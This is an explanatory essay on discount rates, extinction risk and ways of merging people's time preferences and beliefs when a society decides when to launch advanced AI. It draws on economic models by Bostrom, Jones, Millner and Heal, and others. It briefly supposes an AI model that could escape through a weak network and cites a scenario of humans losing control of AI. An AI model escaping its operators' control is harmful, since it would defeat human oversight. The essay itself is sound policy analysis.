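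Technology may also reduce the danger of waiting. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that if any risky technology already exists, further development can lower risk by producing technical solutions sooner and by making people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. In *High risk, low reward*, which Harris (2023) summarises, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the premise that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. That premise is weaker if other dangers persist after the launch, because humanity could then expect a future far shorter than a billion years.

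If the future after a launch is vast, the ordinary years before it hardly affect the total. Individual deaths no longer set the urgency either, because new generations take over. What remains is h, the yearly chance of extinction while waiting, and the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

P = (h + ρ) / (h + ρ + r)

When ρ is zero, this matches a 2021 model by Binder that Bostrom cites. In that model, the best time to launch is when the chance of success improves at the same yearly rate as the background danger reduces it.

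In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If h is 0.1% and there is no pure time preference, the best launch date is about 38 years away, when the launch risk is 0.9%. If ρ is 3%, the best date is 7.5 years away, when the risk is 23%. On this view impatience always favours speed, because a vast future has the same effect in the formula as a very large k. The people most willing to wait are therefore those who count future generations and do not discount their wellbeing. Someone who counts future generations but discounts at 3% would launch sooner than a patient person who cares only about people now alive.

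### Economic growth against extinction

Economists have usually asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when rapid AI progress should continue and when it should stop. As Bostrom describes the model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on η, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as consumption rises.

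For example, suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and can be switched off without losing what it has already produced. Suppose also that people today value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, and that this ratio rises as they get richer. The planner should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches ten, because the 1% risk of extinction then cancels out the 10% gain in consumption.

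| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the planner stops | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| Consumption by then, compared with today | 55 times | 1.57 times |
| Total chance of extinction | 33% | 4.4% |

Pure time preference plays no part in this version. Two equally patient planners could accept different risks, 33% and 4.4%, because they disagreed about how much good it does to become very rich. Bostrom reports that the tolerable risk rises greatly in Jones's model if AI also lowers death rates. That makes sense, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra spending does.

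Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds growth from other sources and the safety progress that people could make during a pause. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code for calculating the best length of pause had found only local optima. The corrected code shows that some pause is best in certain cases, so even a model's conclusion about whether to pause at all needs checking.

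Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world without AI takeover, where consumption grows 1.75% a year, with one where AI runs the economy and growth is much faster. In one scenario, the AI turns out to have the wrong goals and immediately causes extinction. The table shows the highest chance of this that a planner would accept in return for 30% growth.

| | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
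|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| η = 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| η = 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

(Their text gives the figure for η = 1.5 and ρ = 3% as 0.0028%, but the value in their results is 0.0028, or 0.28%.)

Growiec and Prettner's claim that a more patient society would accept more risk holds in the first row, but in the other two the most patient planner accepts the least. When η is 1, the advantage of fast growth widens for ever, so a patient planner sees more to gain. When η is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that a society growing at 1.75% also approaches, so AI brings forward gains that would have come anyway, while extinction is permanent. An impatient planner cares more than a patient one about getting rich early and less about the permanent loss.

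Growiec and Prettner prefer an η above 1, because most estimates of individual attitudes to risk support it, and they conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But the tiny risks they would tolerate also depend on the level of consumption at which life has no value. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, which would fit average spending of $47,000 a year and a zero-value level of $1 a year. With η at 1.5, people today would already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could give them, so almost no risk could be worth taking for the rest. If the zero-value level were $1,000 a year instead, the tolerable risk at a ρ of 3% would rise from 0.28% to about 9%. Their case for caution would still hold, but a government should not treat 0.28% as a safety standard.

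Impatience has a clearer effect when the danger comes late. In another of their scenarios, fast growth is certain to end in extinction after a fixed number of years. With η at 1 and growth at 30%, a planner with a ρ of 1% would accept this only if extinction was at least 85 years away. The limit falls to 42 years at a ρ of 3% and 30 years at 5%. A planner with a ρ of 5% would therefore accept certain extinction when today's toddlers are in their early thirties, which few voters would knowingly agree to.

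### Delays of months rather than decades

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines shorter delays in releasing open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Its welfare formula discounts both the benefits and the harms that begin when a developer releases a model. If waiting only postponed both by the same amount of time, no discount rate could turn a harmful release into a good one, or the reverse. Delay is useful only if something improves in the meantime, for example if defenders get time to prepare before attackers have the same tools.

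Gan studies a developer that spends its first months entirely on safety research and then follows its original development plan. Growing computing power makes the delay less of a sacrifice. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that starts the plan a year late can match the original pace of research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use much of the rest for more safety work.

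Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its targets for danger and delay, the plan lowers the chance of humans irreversibly losing control of AI from 75% to 8%. Customers would lose all the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13% of it over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and they lose 4.1% of the value over five years.

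A customer who looks only two years ahead and thinks only about services would reject the first of these plans, while one who looks five years ahead might consider 13% a reasonable sacrifice. But in Gan's scenario, the whole 75% risk at full speed falls within the first 18 months. Even the customer who looks two years ahead therefore has a strong reason to wait, if they care about losing control of AI as well as using it.

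## Can conflicting discount rates be merged into one?

Nora and Carl have to settle on one policy. Nora's pure time preference is 1% a year and Carl's is 10%. They could average the two rates and discount at 5.5%, but economists more often average the discount factors, because a factor is the value a person puts on a later benefit. For a benefit ten years away, Nora's factor is 0.905 and Carl's is 0.386, so the average is 0.645.

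| Years ahead | Nora's factor | Carl's factor | Average | Effective rate | Carl's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.950 | 5.3% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.386 | 0.645 | 4.5% | 30% |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.009 | 0.308 | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.0001 | 0.185 | 1.7% | 0.02% |

The effective rate is the constant yearly rate that would produce the same average. It starts near the halfway point and falls towards Nora's 1% for benefits further in the future, although nobody has decided to give Nora more say. Carl puts almost no value on anything that happens in 100 years, so he adds almost nothing to the average. A constant 5.5% would give a benefit in 100 years a weight of 0.005, about a fortieth of the weight it gets from the averaged factors.

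The effect can be extreme among experts. Millner and Heal compare two sets of values from the range that economists recommend. With consumption growing at 2% a year, one set makes $1 million in 100 years worth $1 million today, and the other makes it worth $2. The average is $500,001, and the more impatient economist's values account for only $1 of that.

Counting Nora and Carl equally also gives Nora ten times as much influence over policies with permanent effects, because one unit of wellbeing every year for ever is worth 100 units today to her and 10 to Carl. Millner and Heal use weights that make these totals equal, which here means counting Carl's valuations ten times as heavily as Nora's. The effective rate is then 9.1% at one year, 5.7% at 50 and 3.4% at 100. It still approaches 1% eventually, but Carl's preferences affect it for much longer.

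### Gamma discounting

In 2001 the economist Martin Weitzman turned this arithmetic into a schedule of public discount rates. As Dong and colleagues explain, he started from the rates favoured by 2,160 economists with doctorates. The public rate begins at their average and then falls, and it falls faster the more they disagree. The name gamma discounting comes from the gamma distribution, the curve Weitzman used to describe the spread of opinion. For that curve, the rate for one further year, t years from now, is:

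rate = μ / (1 + tσ²/μ)

Here μ is the average answer and σ is the standard deviation. If the answers average 4% with a standard deviation of 3%, the rate falls to 1.9% after 50 years and 1.2% after 100. If everyone agreed, σ would be zero and the rate would never fall.

Some of the spread in these discount rates should not be averaged. In *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, Millner points out that the economists Weitzman surveyed disagreed about facts as well as values. One may have given a high rate because she expected fast growth, which can be checked against evidence, and another because he cared less about later generations.

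Dong and colleagues applied Weitzman's idea to the preferences recorded in the Global Preference Survey. For each respondent, they calculated a social cost of carbon, which is the value today of the damage from emitting one more ton. These costs averaged $30.50 per ton, 5.6 times the $5.40 they got by putting the respondents' average preferences into the model.

A patient minority produces most of that increase. The median respondent's figure is $7, and the average is higher than the figure for 77% of respondents. Dong and colleagues find that a larger share of people with a rate of exactly zero raises the cost, but a wider spread of time preferences does not reliably do so. Their calibration does not allow negative rates, so some of those zeros may come from the method.

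In the other calculations, the increase ranged from 2.7 times to 195 times. The largest came from a model in which warming brings benefits at first and damage later, so people with high discount rates give most weight to the benefits and people with low rates give most weight to the damage. Hasty AI deployment could follow the same pattern, with quick gains and slow harm, and the method of averaging could then matter more than any individual rate.

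### Why the pair abandon their own plan

Suppose Nora and Carl can have 10 units of wellbeing now or 15 in ten years. They must also plan for a later choice between 10 units in year 30 and 15 in year 40. For each choice, they add up their valuations of each option and pick the one with the larger total.

| Option | Nora | Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units now | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 15 units in ten years | 13.6 | 5.8 | 19.4 |
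| 10 units in year 30 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 8.0 |
| 15 units in year 40 | 10.1 | 0.3 | 10.4 |

They take the 10 units now, but plan to wait for the 15 in the later choice. When year 30 arrives, that choice is between 10 units immediately and 15 in ten years. If they still add up their valuations in the same way, they will take the 10 and drop the plan.

Nora always prefers to wait and Carl never does, but Carl cares much less when the choice is far off. He would lose 4.2 units by waiting today and Nora would gain 3.6, so he prevails. Seen from today, he would lose only 0.2 by waiting in year 30 and she would gain 2.7, so she prevails. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that a group always becomes less patient as a choice gets closer if it uses fixed weights to add up the valuations of people with different discount rates, even if each person is perfectly consistent. They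 call this pattern present bias.

The reversal can come late. Suppose a powerful AI system will be ready in five years, and that releasing it then is worth 10 units while releasing it ten years later is worth 15. Nora and Carl would vote for the delay today and support it for about three years, then abandon it roughly two years before the system was ready. A survey taken today would record support for a delay that the same people would not carry out, even though their values had not changed.

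### What no merging rule can do

A constant compromise rate would avoid the reversal, but it can lead to a decision that both sides oppose. Suppose a policy adds 9 units of wellbeing today, removes 75 in 25 years and adds 100 in 50 years.

| | Today | In 25 years | In 50 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, 1% | +9 | −58.5 | +60.8 | +11.3 |
| Carl, 10% | +9 | −6.9 | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Compromise, 5% | +9 | −22.1 | +8.7 | −4.4 |

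Carl likes the policy because he gets something now and hardly minds the later loss. Nora likes it because the final gain outweighs the loss. A state that discounts at 5% would reject it, which violates the Pareto principle.

The general result concerns three properties that are easy to confuse. Time consistency means that a plan made today is still preferred when its date arrives, if no one has learned anything new. Time invariance means that the rule depends only on how far off outcomes are, not on the calendar date. Stationarity means that a ranking made today does not change when both options move further into the future by the same amount. Nora and Carl's averaged factors are not stationary, since the pair prefer 10 units to 15 now but not in year 30.

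Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, show that any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. If people's discount rates differ, a rule that respects unanimity and takes account of more than one person cannot be stationary, so it must give up either time consistency or time invariance.

Jackson and Yariv proved that if people's discount rates differ, a collective rule that is time consistent, is time invariant and respects unanimity must adopt one person's rate and ignore everyone else's. The published version of their proof, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), presents the result as showing that collective choice must be inconsistent over time. As Millner and Heal point out, that wording is too strong, because the paper's definition of consistency includes time invariance, which is a separate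 property.

The proof assumes that each person discounts at a constant rate, that the collective ranking responds smoothly to changes in what people receive, and that outcomes are spread over several dates. If each option delivered one benefit on one day, a compromise rate would respect unanimity, because the only question would be how much extra benefit would justify a longer wait. That exception might cover a single vaccine delivery, but a launch of advanced AI would affect every later year.

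Jackson and Yariv also assume that everyone gets the same outcome. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, reaches a similar conclusion without that assumption. He finds that people's preferences must meet strict conditions for a rule that respects the Pareto principle to be time consistent and ignore the past. For the rule's rankings to be stationary too, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. He concludes that real preferences are unlikely to meet these conditions.

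### An experiment with coloured tokens

People who try to be fair to both the patient and the impatient seem to show present bias. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked volunteers to act as planners for other people. Three quarters of the planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2% treated near and distant choices alike.

In the working paper's experiment, sixty people at a Californian university acted as planners, each making 38 choices on behalf of groups of three, and other participants received the money. The delays were simulated with tokens of three colours, which stood for three dates, and each group member had a personal exchange rate that imitated a discount factor. For someone with a factor of 0.9, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one 0.9 cents and a grey one 0.81 cents. Planners usually saw only the resulting payoffs,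 so that errors in arithmetic would not affect the results.

In one pair of choices, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2, the second had a discount factor of 0.9, and the third received 80 cents whatever happened.

| Option | First member | Second member | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens at the first date | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens at the second date | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
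| 105 tokens at the second date | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens at the third date | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

More than a third of the planners chose the earlier tokens in the first comparison and the later tokens in the second. Across all comparisons of this kind, 45 of the 60 planners were present-biased and one was consistent. The others showed the opposite bias or no clear pattern.

A planner who picks the larger total in this table will automatically show present bias, so the experiment mainly reveals how people weigh others' interests. A little under a third of the planners behaved as if they cared only about the total. The rest also disliked unequal payoffs, most of them mildly.

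Millner and Heal raise a more serious objection, that the experiment tested stationarity rather than time consistency. No planner returned to an earlier decision after time had passed, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would abandon a plan. Millner and Heal also point to a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which found that many couples' choices fit a consistent plan if each partner's influence is allowed to change over the years. Real groups may therefore be more consistent over time than the laboratory result suggests.

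### Letting influence change with time

Millner and Heal's own solution is to drop time invariance and let each person's weight shrink at that person's discount rate. Nora and Carl begin with equal weights, but Nora has 70% of the total weight after ten years and 93% after 30. In year 30, when they choose between 10 units immediately and 15 ten years later, waiting is worth 13.0 units to the pair, so they wait as planned.

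Millner and Heal defend the method with a story about twins who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives each twin half. Ten years later, the impatient sister has spent most of her share and the patient one has saved most of hers. A time-invariant planner would see two women of 70 with equal claims, and would take money from the saver to divide what is left equally. Most people would find that unfair, because the spender has already enjoyed most of her share.

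The defence works less well for the pace of AI. The sisters had separate shares, which each could spend as she liked. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a review of this research, distinguishes such private consumption from common consumption, where everyone gets the same thing at the same time. A launch date is common, so if the state delays for 30 years, Carl waits as long as Nora and gets nothing extra in the meantime. Yet his weight falls to 7%, because the formula depends on how much he cared about year 30 at the beginning, not on what he received. He would then have almost no say in the next decision, even though he lost the first.

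The method also needs a starting date, and people born after that date have no part in the original bargain. Millner and Heal accept this. They think time consistency suits a fixed group of people, but time invariance better describes successive generations, since each new public will probably weigh its own members' opinions afresh.

### Counting people who come later

The economists Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke keep time consistency and time invariance but weaken the Pareto principle. In their version, which Millner and Heal explain, a planner must follow a preference only if everyone alive now and everyone who will live later shares it, each judging from their own time. The planner can then use a single constant discount rate without being a dictator.

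The difficulty is how low the rate has to be. If everyone benefits from consumption in the same way, it only has to be below the highest individual rate, which for Nora and Carl is 10%. If people's tastes differ, as they surely do, it must be below the lowest individual rate, which is 1%.

The planner's concern for Nora's tastes in any future year can come only from people who share them. Nora discounts that year at 1%. Any later person with the same tastes discounts it less, because it is closer to them, so counting that person increases the planner's concern. That concern must therefore fade more slowly than 1% a year. A constant rate applies to everybody's tastes, so it must be lower than the most patient person's rate.

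Such a planner can overrule every living citizen. Suppose a policy costs 10 units today and brings 15 in 50 years. Nora values the later benefit at 9.1 units today and Carl values it at 0.1, so both reject the policy. The planner uses a discount rate of 0.5%, values the benefit at 11.7, and adopts the policy. The planner may be right, because the people who gain in 50 years count too. But one exceptionally patient citizen could lower the rate for everyone, however many others disagreed.

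### Planners who may change their minds

Millner asks Nora and Carl each to admit that a future decision-maker may hold the other's view, and to give that person's judgement some weight. In a later version of the work, published in 2020, he calls people who do this non-dogmatic. He does not ask them to merge their rates.

Suppose Nora allows a 2.5% chance each year of coming round to Carl's view, which means a change of mind about once every 40 years. Her assessment of the future is then:

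wellbeing this year + 0.990 × (97.5% of next year's assessment by Nora's standards + 2.5% of next year's assessment by Carl's)

Carl does the same with the roles reversed and his own factor of 0.909. Each later year's assessments contain the same mixture of views about the following year, so the two sets of values become more thoroughly mixed the further ahead Nora and Carl look.

| Years ahead | Nora's effective rate | Carl's effective rate |
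|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 8.8% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Very distant future | 2.9% | 2.9% |

They end up agreeing on a discount rate for the distant future while keeping their own views of the next few years. That rate depends on how open-minded they are. If each gives the other's view as much weight as their own, it is 5.3%. As the chance of a change of mind approaches zero, it approaches Nora's 1%.

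This is an attractive way to handle good-faith disagreement between officials, but a convinced opponent of discounting has little reason to accept it. Someone who agrees with Ramsey that pure time preference is indefensible may well expect a few successors to discount, but she will regard that as a mistake to guard against and need not give it weight just because she predicts it.

### Acting only where every rate agrees

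A more cautious government might act only when every reasonable discount rate supports the same decision. Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique (2018) give a formal basis for a similar rule. As Millner and Heal describe it, the planner considers a range of possible weights for the different rates and judges each future by the weights that make it look worst. If the range includes all possible weights, and the planner applies the rule to the change a policy would make, the policy passes only if it is an improvement at every rate.

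The policy that brings 9 units today, then takes away 75 and later brings 100 would pass, since both Nora and Carl want it. Each of them is consistent, so if they both support a future change today, they will both still support it when it arrives, unless they learn something new.

However, the test often gives no answer. Waiting ten years for 15 units fails because Carl would rather have 10 now, and taking the 10 now fails because Nora would rather wait. The result then depends on which option counts as the status quo. Carl gets his way if developers may release a system unless the state objects, and Nora gets hers if they need permission first. Whoever chose the default would therefore decide the outcome, even though the rule was meant to avoid taking sides.

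*Time consistent institutional design* argues that a government can look for a plan that is undominated at every date, rather than the best plan at each date. A plan can meet that standard in two successive periods without being the best choice in either. But many plans may qualify, so a government would still need another way to choose among them.

Governments could also accept inconsistency. Millner and Heal see no practical difficulty for small projects, where officials can apply the falling rate afresh each year. For large decisions, each government has to guess what its successors will do. In one model, a series of committees decide how much society should consume, each expecting later committees to follow their own preferences. If η is 1 and Nora and Carl have equal weight, the committees together behave like a single person with a pure time preference of 1.8%. The outcome is predictable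 but wasteful, because every committee knows of a plan it would prefer but cannot make the others follow.

### A delay of years with effects that last centuries

Most proposals for slowing AI involve a delay of a few years, and the merged rate hardly falls over so short a period. For Nora and Carl, it is 5.3% at one year and 4.9% at five. The disagreement about how to discount the centuries afterwards still matters, because the value of a safe launch depends on that rate.

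Suppose a successful launch brings one unit of wellbeing every year for ever, and a failed launch brings nothing. Launching now carries a 10% chance of failure. The table shows how far a three-year delay would have to reduce that chance to be worthwhile. (Like the sum for Ruth and Imran, this one leaves out ordinary life before the launch.)

| How the state values the future | Chance of failure must fall below |
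|---|---|
| Nora's rate, 1% | 7.3% |
| Carl's rate, 10% | no reduction is enough |
| Constant compromise rate, 5.5% | no reduction is enough |
| Average of their factors, equal weights | 5.3% |
| Average of their factors, weighted to make their totals equal | no reduction is enough |
| A rate below everyone's, 0.5% | 8.6% |

At the compromise rate, the state would refuse to wait three years even if the delay removed the danger. With averaged factors and equal weights, it would wait to reduce the danger from 10% to 5%, because a permanent benefit is worth 100 units to Nora and only 10 to Carl. If the weights instead made their totals equal, the state would again refuse to wait. The choice of weights therefore decides this case, and it requires a judgement about fairness that none of the theorems provides.

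Some solutions matter much less here. Letting influence change with time, for example, would raise Nora's share of the weight only from 50% to 56% over three years. That might prevent a reversal in a close case, but it would not settle the disagreement about the delay.

Feng and Ke's approach has far more effect, because it sets the value of all the later years. At a discount rate of 0.5%, a fall in the danger from 10% to 8.6% is enough to justify waiting. A government that adopted this approach would accept almost any short delay that made AI noticeably safer, whatever its present citizens thought.

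Millner's approach narrows the dispute but doesn't end it. If Nora and Carl each have a 2.5% chance per year of changing their minds, Nora values the permanent benefit at 40 units instead of 100, and Carl values it at 16 instead of 10. Nora would then wait three years only if the danger fell below 2.9%, while Carl would still refuse to wait. Being open to the other's view brings their valuations of the long run closer, mostly by making Nora less willing to wait. Requiring agreement at every discount rate doesn't settle whether to accept this delay, so the default would apply.

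### Postponing again and again

Present bias made Nora and Carl take a benefit early after planning to wait. It can also make a group put off a launch indefinitely if the harm comes before the benefit. Suppose launching causes 10 units of harm on the day, through danger and disruption, and brings 15 units of benefit ten years later. Nora would launch today, but Carl would rather not launch at all.

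Their valuations of launching today add up to a loss of 0.6 units. Launching in two years would bring a small gain, and the best date is about 28 years away, with a gain of 2.4 units. But if they use the same weights in year 28, launching that day will again look like a loss and the best date will again be 28 years off, so they will keep planning a launch without ever carrying it out. If they instead let the weights change over time, counting from the original date, as Millner and Heal propose, they will launch in year 28 as planned.

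Bostrom raises this danger in a footnote, using the example of a swimmer who has decided to go in but stops at the edge of the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain this hesitation. When a launch date arrives, people may likewise think "not today", and think it again on each new date.

He adds that this could happen even if nobody was inconsistent. Suppose the people in charge are never very old or very ill, so waiting a few decades suits them. After those decades, a new group is in charge, and waiting suits them too. Each group chooses reasonably for itself, but people who are old or ill never get the launch that would have helped them.

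Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless postponement in most cases, since one of them will eventually go ahead. He is more worried about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide freedom to set the date. A pause could therefore most easily become permanent under the arrangements that make it easiest to enforce.

A government can postpone a launch and still be time-consistent if it has learned something new, and a failed safety test is a good reason to wait. Bostrom models a developer that tests its system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, then decides whether to launch or keep working. The developer launches earlier after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. If a government writes down in advance which results would justify a launch, outsiders can at least tell whether it is waiting for evidence or just putting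 off the decision. But as Bostrom notes, such tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them, and a government that does not want to launch can always ask for one more test.

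## What if citizens also disagree about the risk?

The methods for merging Nora's and Carl's discount rates assume that a rate reflects how much someone cares about later wellbeing. But a rate like Carl's 10% could also come from fear, as could Imran's answer about a benefit in ten years. Someone with pure time preference ρ who expects a constant yearly hazard h weights a benefit t years away by [(1 − h)/(1 + ρ)]^t. Suppose Dora has no pure time preference but believes that each year brings a 9.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, whatever any government does. She gives a benefit in ten years a weight of 0.39, as Carl does, and their weights match just as closely for every other date.

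Carl and Dora behave differently only when something could change the hazard or their view of it. Dora would pay a great deal for a programme that halved the hazard, while Carl, who sees no such hazard, would pay nothing. If evidence showed that the danger was negligible, Dora would give a benefit in ten years its full weight, while Carl would still give it 0.39. The average with Nora's 0.905 would then be 0.95 for Dora and 0.645 for Carl. A state that merged the rates without checking the reasons for them would keep discounting the future for a negligible danger. If the danger was real, the state might count it twice, once in its own forecast and again in its citizens' apparent impatience.

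### Agreement for opposite reasons

Agreement on a policy can also conceal differences in belief. Anna and Bruno both want the state to deploy a powerful AI system. Anna thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely but would find it unbearable, while Bruno thinks it is quite likely but not so terrible. Both assign a value of zero to not deploying the system.

| | Anna | Bruno | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
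| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 30% | 15.5% |
| Value of success | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Value of catastrophe | −500 | −20 | −260 |
| Expected value of deployment | +4.9 | +1.0 | −31.9 |

A state that averaged their beliefs and their values would reject a policy they both support. Most of the loss comes from combining Bruno's 30% with Anna's −500, which gives −143. Neither holds both opinions, but Anna stands to lose that much if Bruno is right about the danger.

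The figure of −31.9 also assumes that success is worth the same to Anna and Bruno. If the state gave each person a 100-point scale from catastrophe to success, the average would favour deployment by about 2 points. Bruno may also be imagining a disaster that society would recover from, while Anna may be imagining extinction. If so, a clearer question would remove some of the disagreement.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, an international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a neighbour that is modernising fast. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The others want it because they expect it to make life a little more convenient without threatening that way of life. A new AI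 system could similarly win support both from people who hope it will end most paid work and from people who are sure it won't.

The Pareto principle would require the state to build the bridge, since everyone prefers it. Mongin objects that a preference is not in itself a reason, because people may just have a taste for something or may have overlooked its consequences. The state therefore has to look at their reasons. When those conflict, it cannot choose between them without a judgement of its own, which the Pareto principle does not provide. He concludes only that the agreement gives the state no reason to build, not that it should refuse. He also distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic authority, since a unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate even when it is poor evidence that the decision is good.

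Anna and Bruno both expect that refusing deployment would leave them worse off by their own standards, but they cannot both be right about the risk. Deployment is a good choice for both if the risk is 1%, but a terrible one for Anna if it is 30%, and she would say so herself if she knew. A state that knows why they agree has good reason to investigate the risk before acting on their agreement.

### Why no compromise belief works

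Economists had already found a deeper difficulty. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, asked whether a group could decide as a rational individual does, by settling on probabilities and values separately and then choosing the option with the highest expected value. They imposed four conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
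- The group's values depend only on its members' values.
- When all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- The group never chooses an option when its members would all prefer another.

They proved that a procedure for combining beliefs meets these conditions only if it is dictatorial, meaning the group adopts one member's probabilities and ignores everyone else's.

A second policy shows why a compromise fails. Suppose deployment goes ahead, and the state considers an emergency programme that would prevent all the harm from a catastrophe, at a cost of 4 to each citizen. The last three columns give the result when the group averages Anna's and Bruno's values and uses the probability shown.

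| Policy | Anna | Bruno | Group at 1% | Group at 15.5% | Group at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | +4.9 | +1.0 | +7.3 | −31.9 | −71.0 |
| Emergency programme | +1.0 | +2.0 | −1.4 | +36.3 | +74.0 |

Anna and Bruno each want both policies. The group rejects the emergency programme if it uses Anna's belief, and rejects deployment if it uses Bruno's belief or the average. It would approve both if it used a belief of 2%, but one could then design another policy that Anna and Bruno both want and the group rejects. Even adopting one person's belief does not prevent such rejections, because the group still averages their values.

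At least one of the four conditions must therefore be dropped. Mongin shows that a closely related theorem depends on applying the Pareto principle to at least one case of spurious unanimity, and that the contradiction disappears when the principle applies only where people agree for the same reasons. Economists have proposed several ways to restrict the principle.

### Averaging both beliefs and values

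*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) begins with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing (and dying) at −5, and calling off the duel at 0. Each prefers to fight because he is at least 85% sure he will win. They cannot both be right, and if they had similar beliefs, they would stay at home.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto principle only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If every citizen is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's values are a weighted sum of its members' values and its beliefs are a weighted average of their beliefs. Anna and Bruno disagree about the probabilities, so the condition does not require the state to follow their shared preference, and the state may average their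 beliefs and refuse to deploy. However, the theorem does not determine the weights. With equal weights the averaged risk is 15.5%, but if Anna's belief counted nine times as much as Bruno's, it would be 3.9%.

A more serious objection is that averaging can discard evidence. Suppose an urn contains nine black balls for every white one, and two people each draw a ball and put it back without showing the other. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Anyone who drew white will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 10%, the average is 10%, but anyone who hears both answers knows that both drew white and the number is certainly even. Mongin, who uses this example, adds that the problem disappears once the two hear each other's answers, because both then revise their own.

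AI inspectors could be in the same position. One might find that a model can break into computers, and another that the network it runs on has weak security. Each might put the chance that the model escapes at 5%, while a minister who knew both facts would put it far higher. Experts should compare their evidence before anyone averages their estimates.

Averaging also makes the result depend on whether the group averages before or after it considers new evidence. Suppose Anna and Bruno learn of a test result that is ten times as likely if the system will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. Anna's estimate rises from 1% to 9% and Bruno's from 30% to 81%, so their new average is 45%. If they had first averaged their original estimates, getting 15.5%, and then updated on the test result, they would have reached 65%.

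Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that, under mild conditions, a group can avoid this inconsistency only by combining beliefs geometrically. With two possible outcomes and equal weights, that means multiplying the two people's odds and taking the square root. Combining Anna's and Bruno's odds this way gives a 6% risk before the test and 40% after it, whether they combine their odds before or after updating on the result. At 6%, their averaged values still count against deployment, but by 7 points instead of 32.

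### Ruling out bets

A later proposal interferes less with what people want. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare a bet on the price of oil with an investment in a new company. Ann thinks oil will probably cost more than $100 a barrel in a year and Bill thinks it probably won't, so both are happy to bet. No single belief could make the bet attractive to both. The company's founder gives it a 90% chance of success and her investor gives it only 30%, but the deal would still suit both if he shared her estimate, because he is more willing to bear the risk.

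Gilboa and colleagues therefore count a change as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it, and if there is at least one belief they could all share and still prefer it. The test blocks the oil bet and the duel but allows the investment. A regulator doesn't need to know what the parties really believe, which helps if they might misreport their beliefs.

Anna and Bruno's agreement passes this test. At a shared risk of 1%, deployment is worth 4.9 to her and 9.7 to him, and both would favour it at any shared risk below about 2%. This shows that their agreement could be reasonable, but the actual risk could still be higher. The test was designed to catch bets, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas a catastrophe would hurt both Anna and Bruno.

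The shared belief does not have to be one that anybody holds. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that if people disagree, some of them must be wrong, and all of them might be. But they admit that someone could make a failing policy pass the test by adding a far-fetched outcome in which it brings everyone "eternal bliss", because everybody would favour the policy if they believed in that outcome. This is a serious weakness for decisions about AI, because developers already describe a future without disease or poverty. Almost any launch would pass if that future counted as a possible outcome.

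A stricter test, suggested by another economist, requires everyone to prefer the change at every belief that any of them holds. Anna and Bruno's agreement would fail it, because deployment would be worth −143 to Anna if the risk were Bruno's 30%. But under this rule, one citizen who was certain of disaster could block every launch. To prevent this, the state would have to decide which beliefs were reasonable enough to count, so it would need its own view of the risk.

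### How far informed people differ

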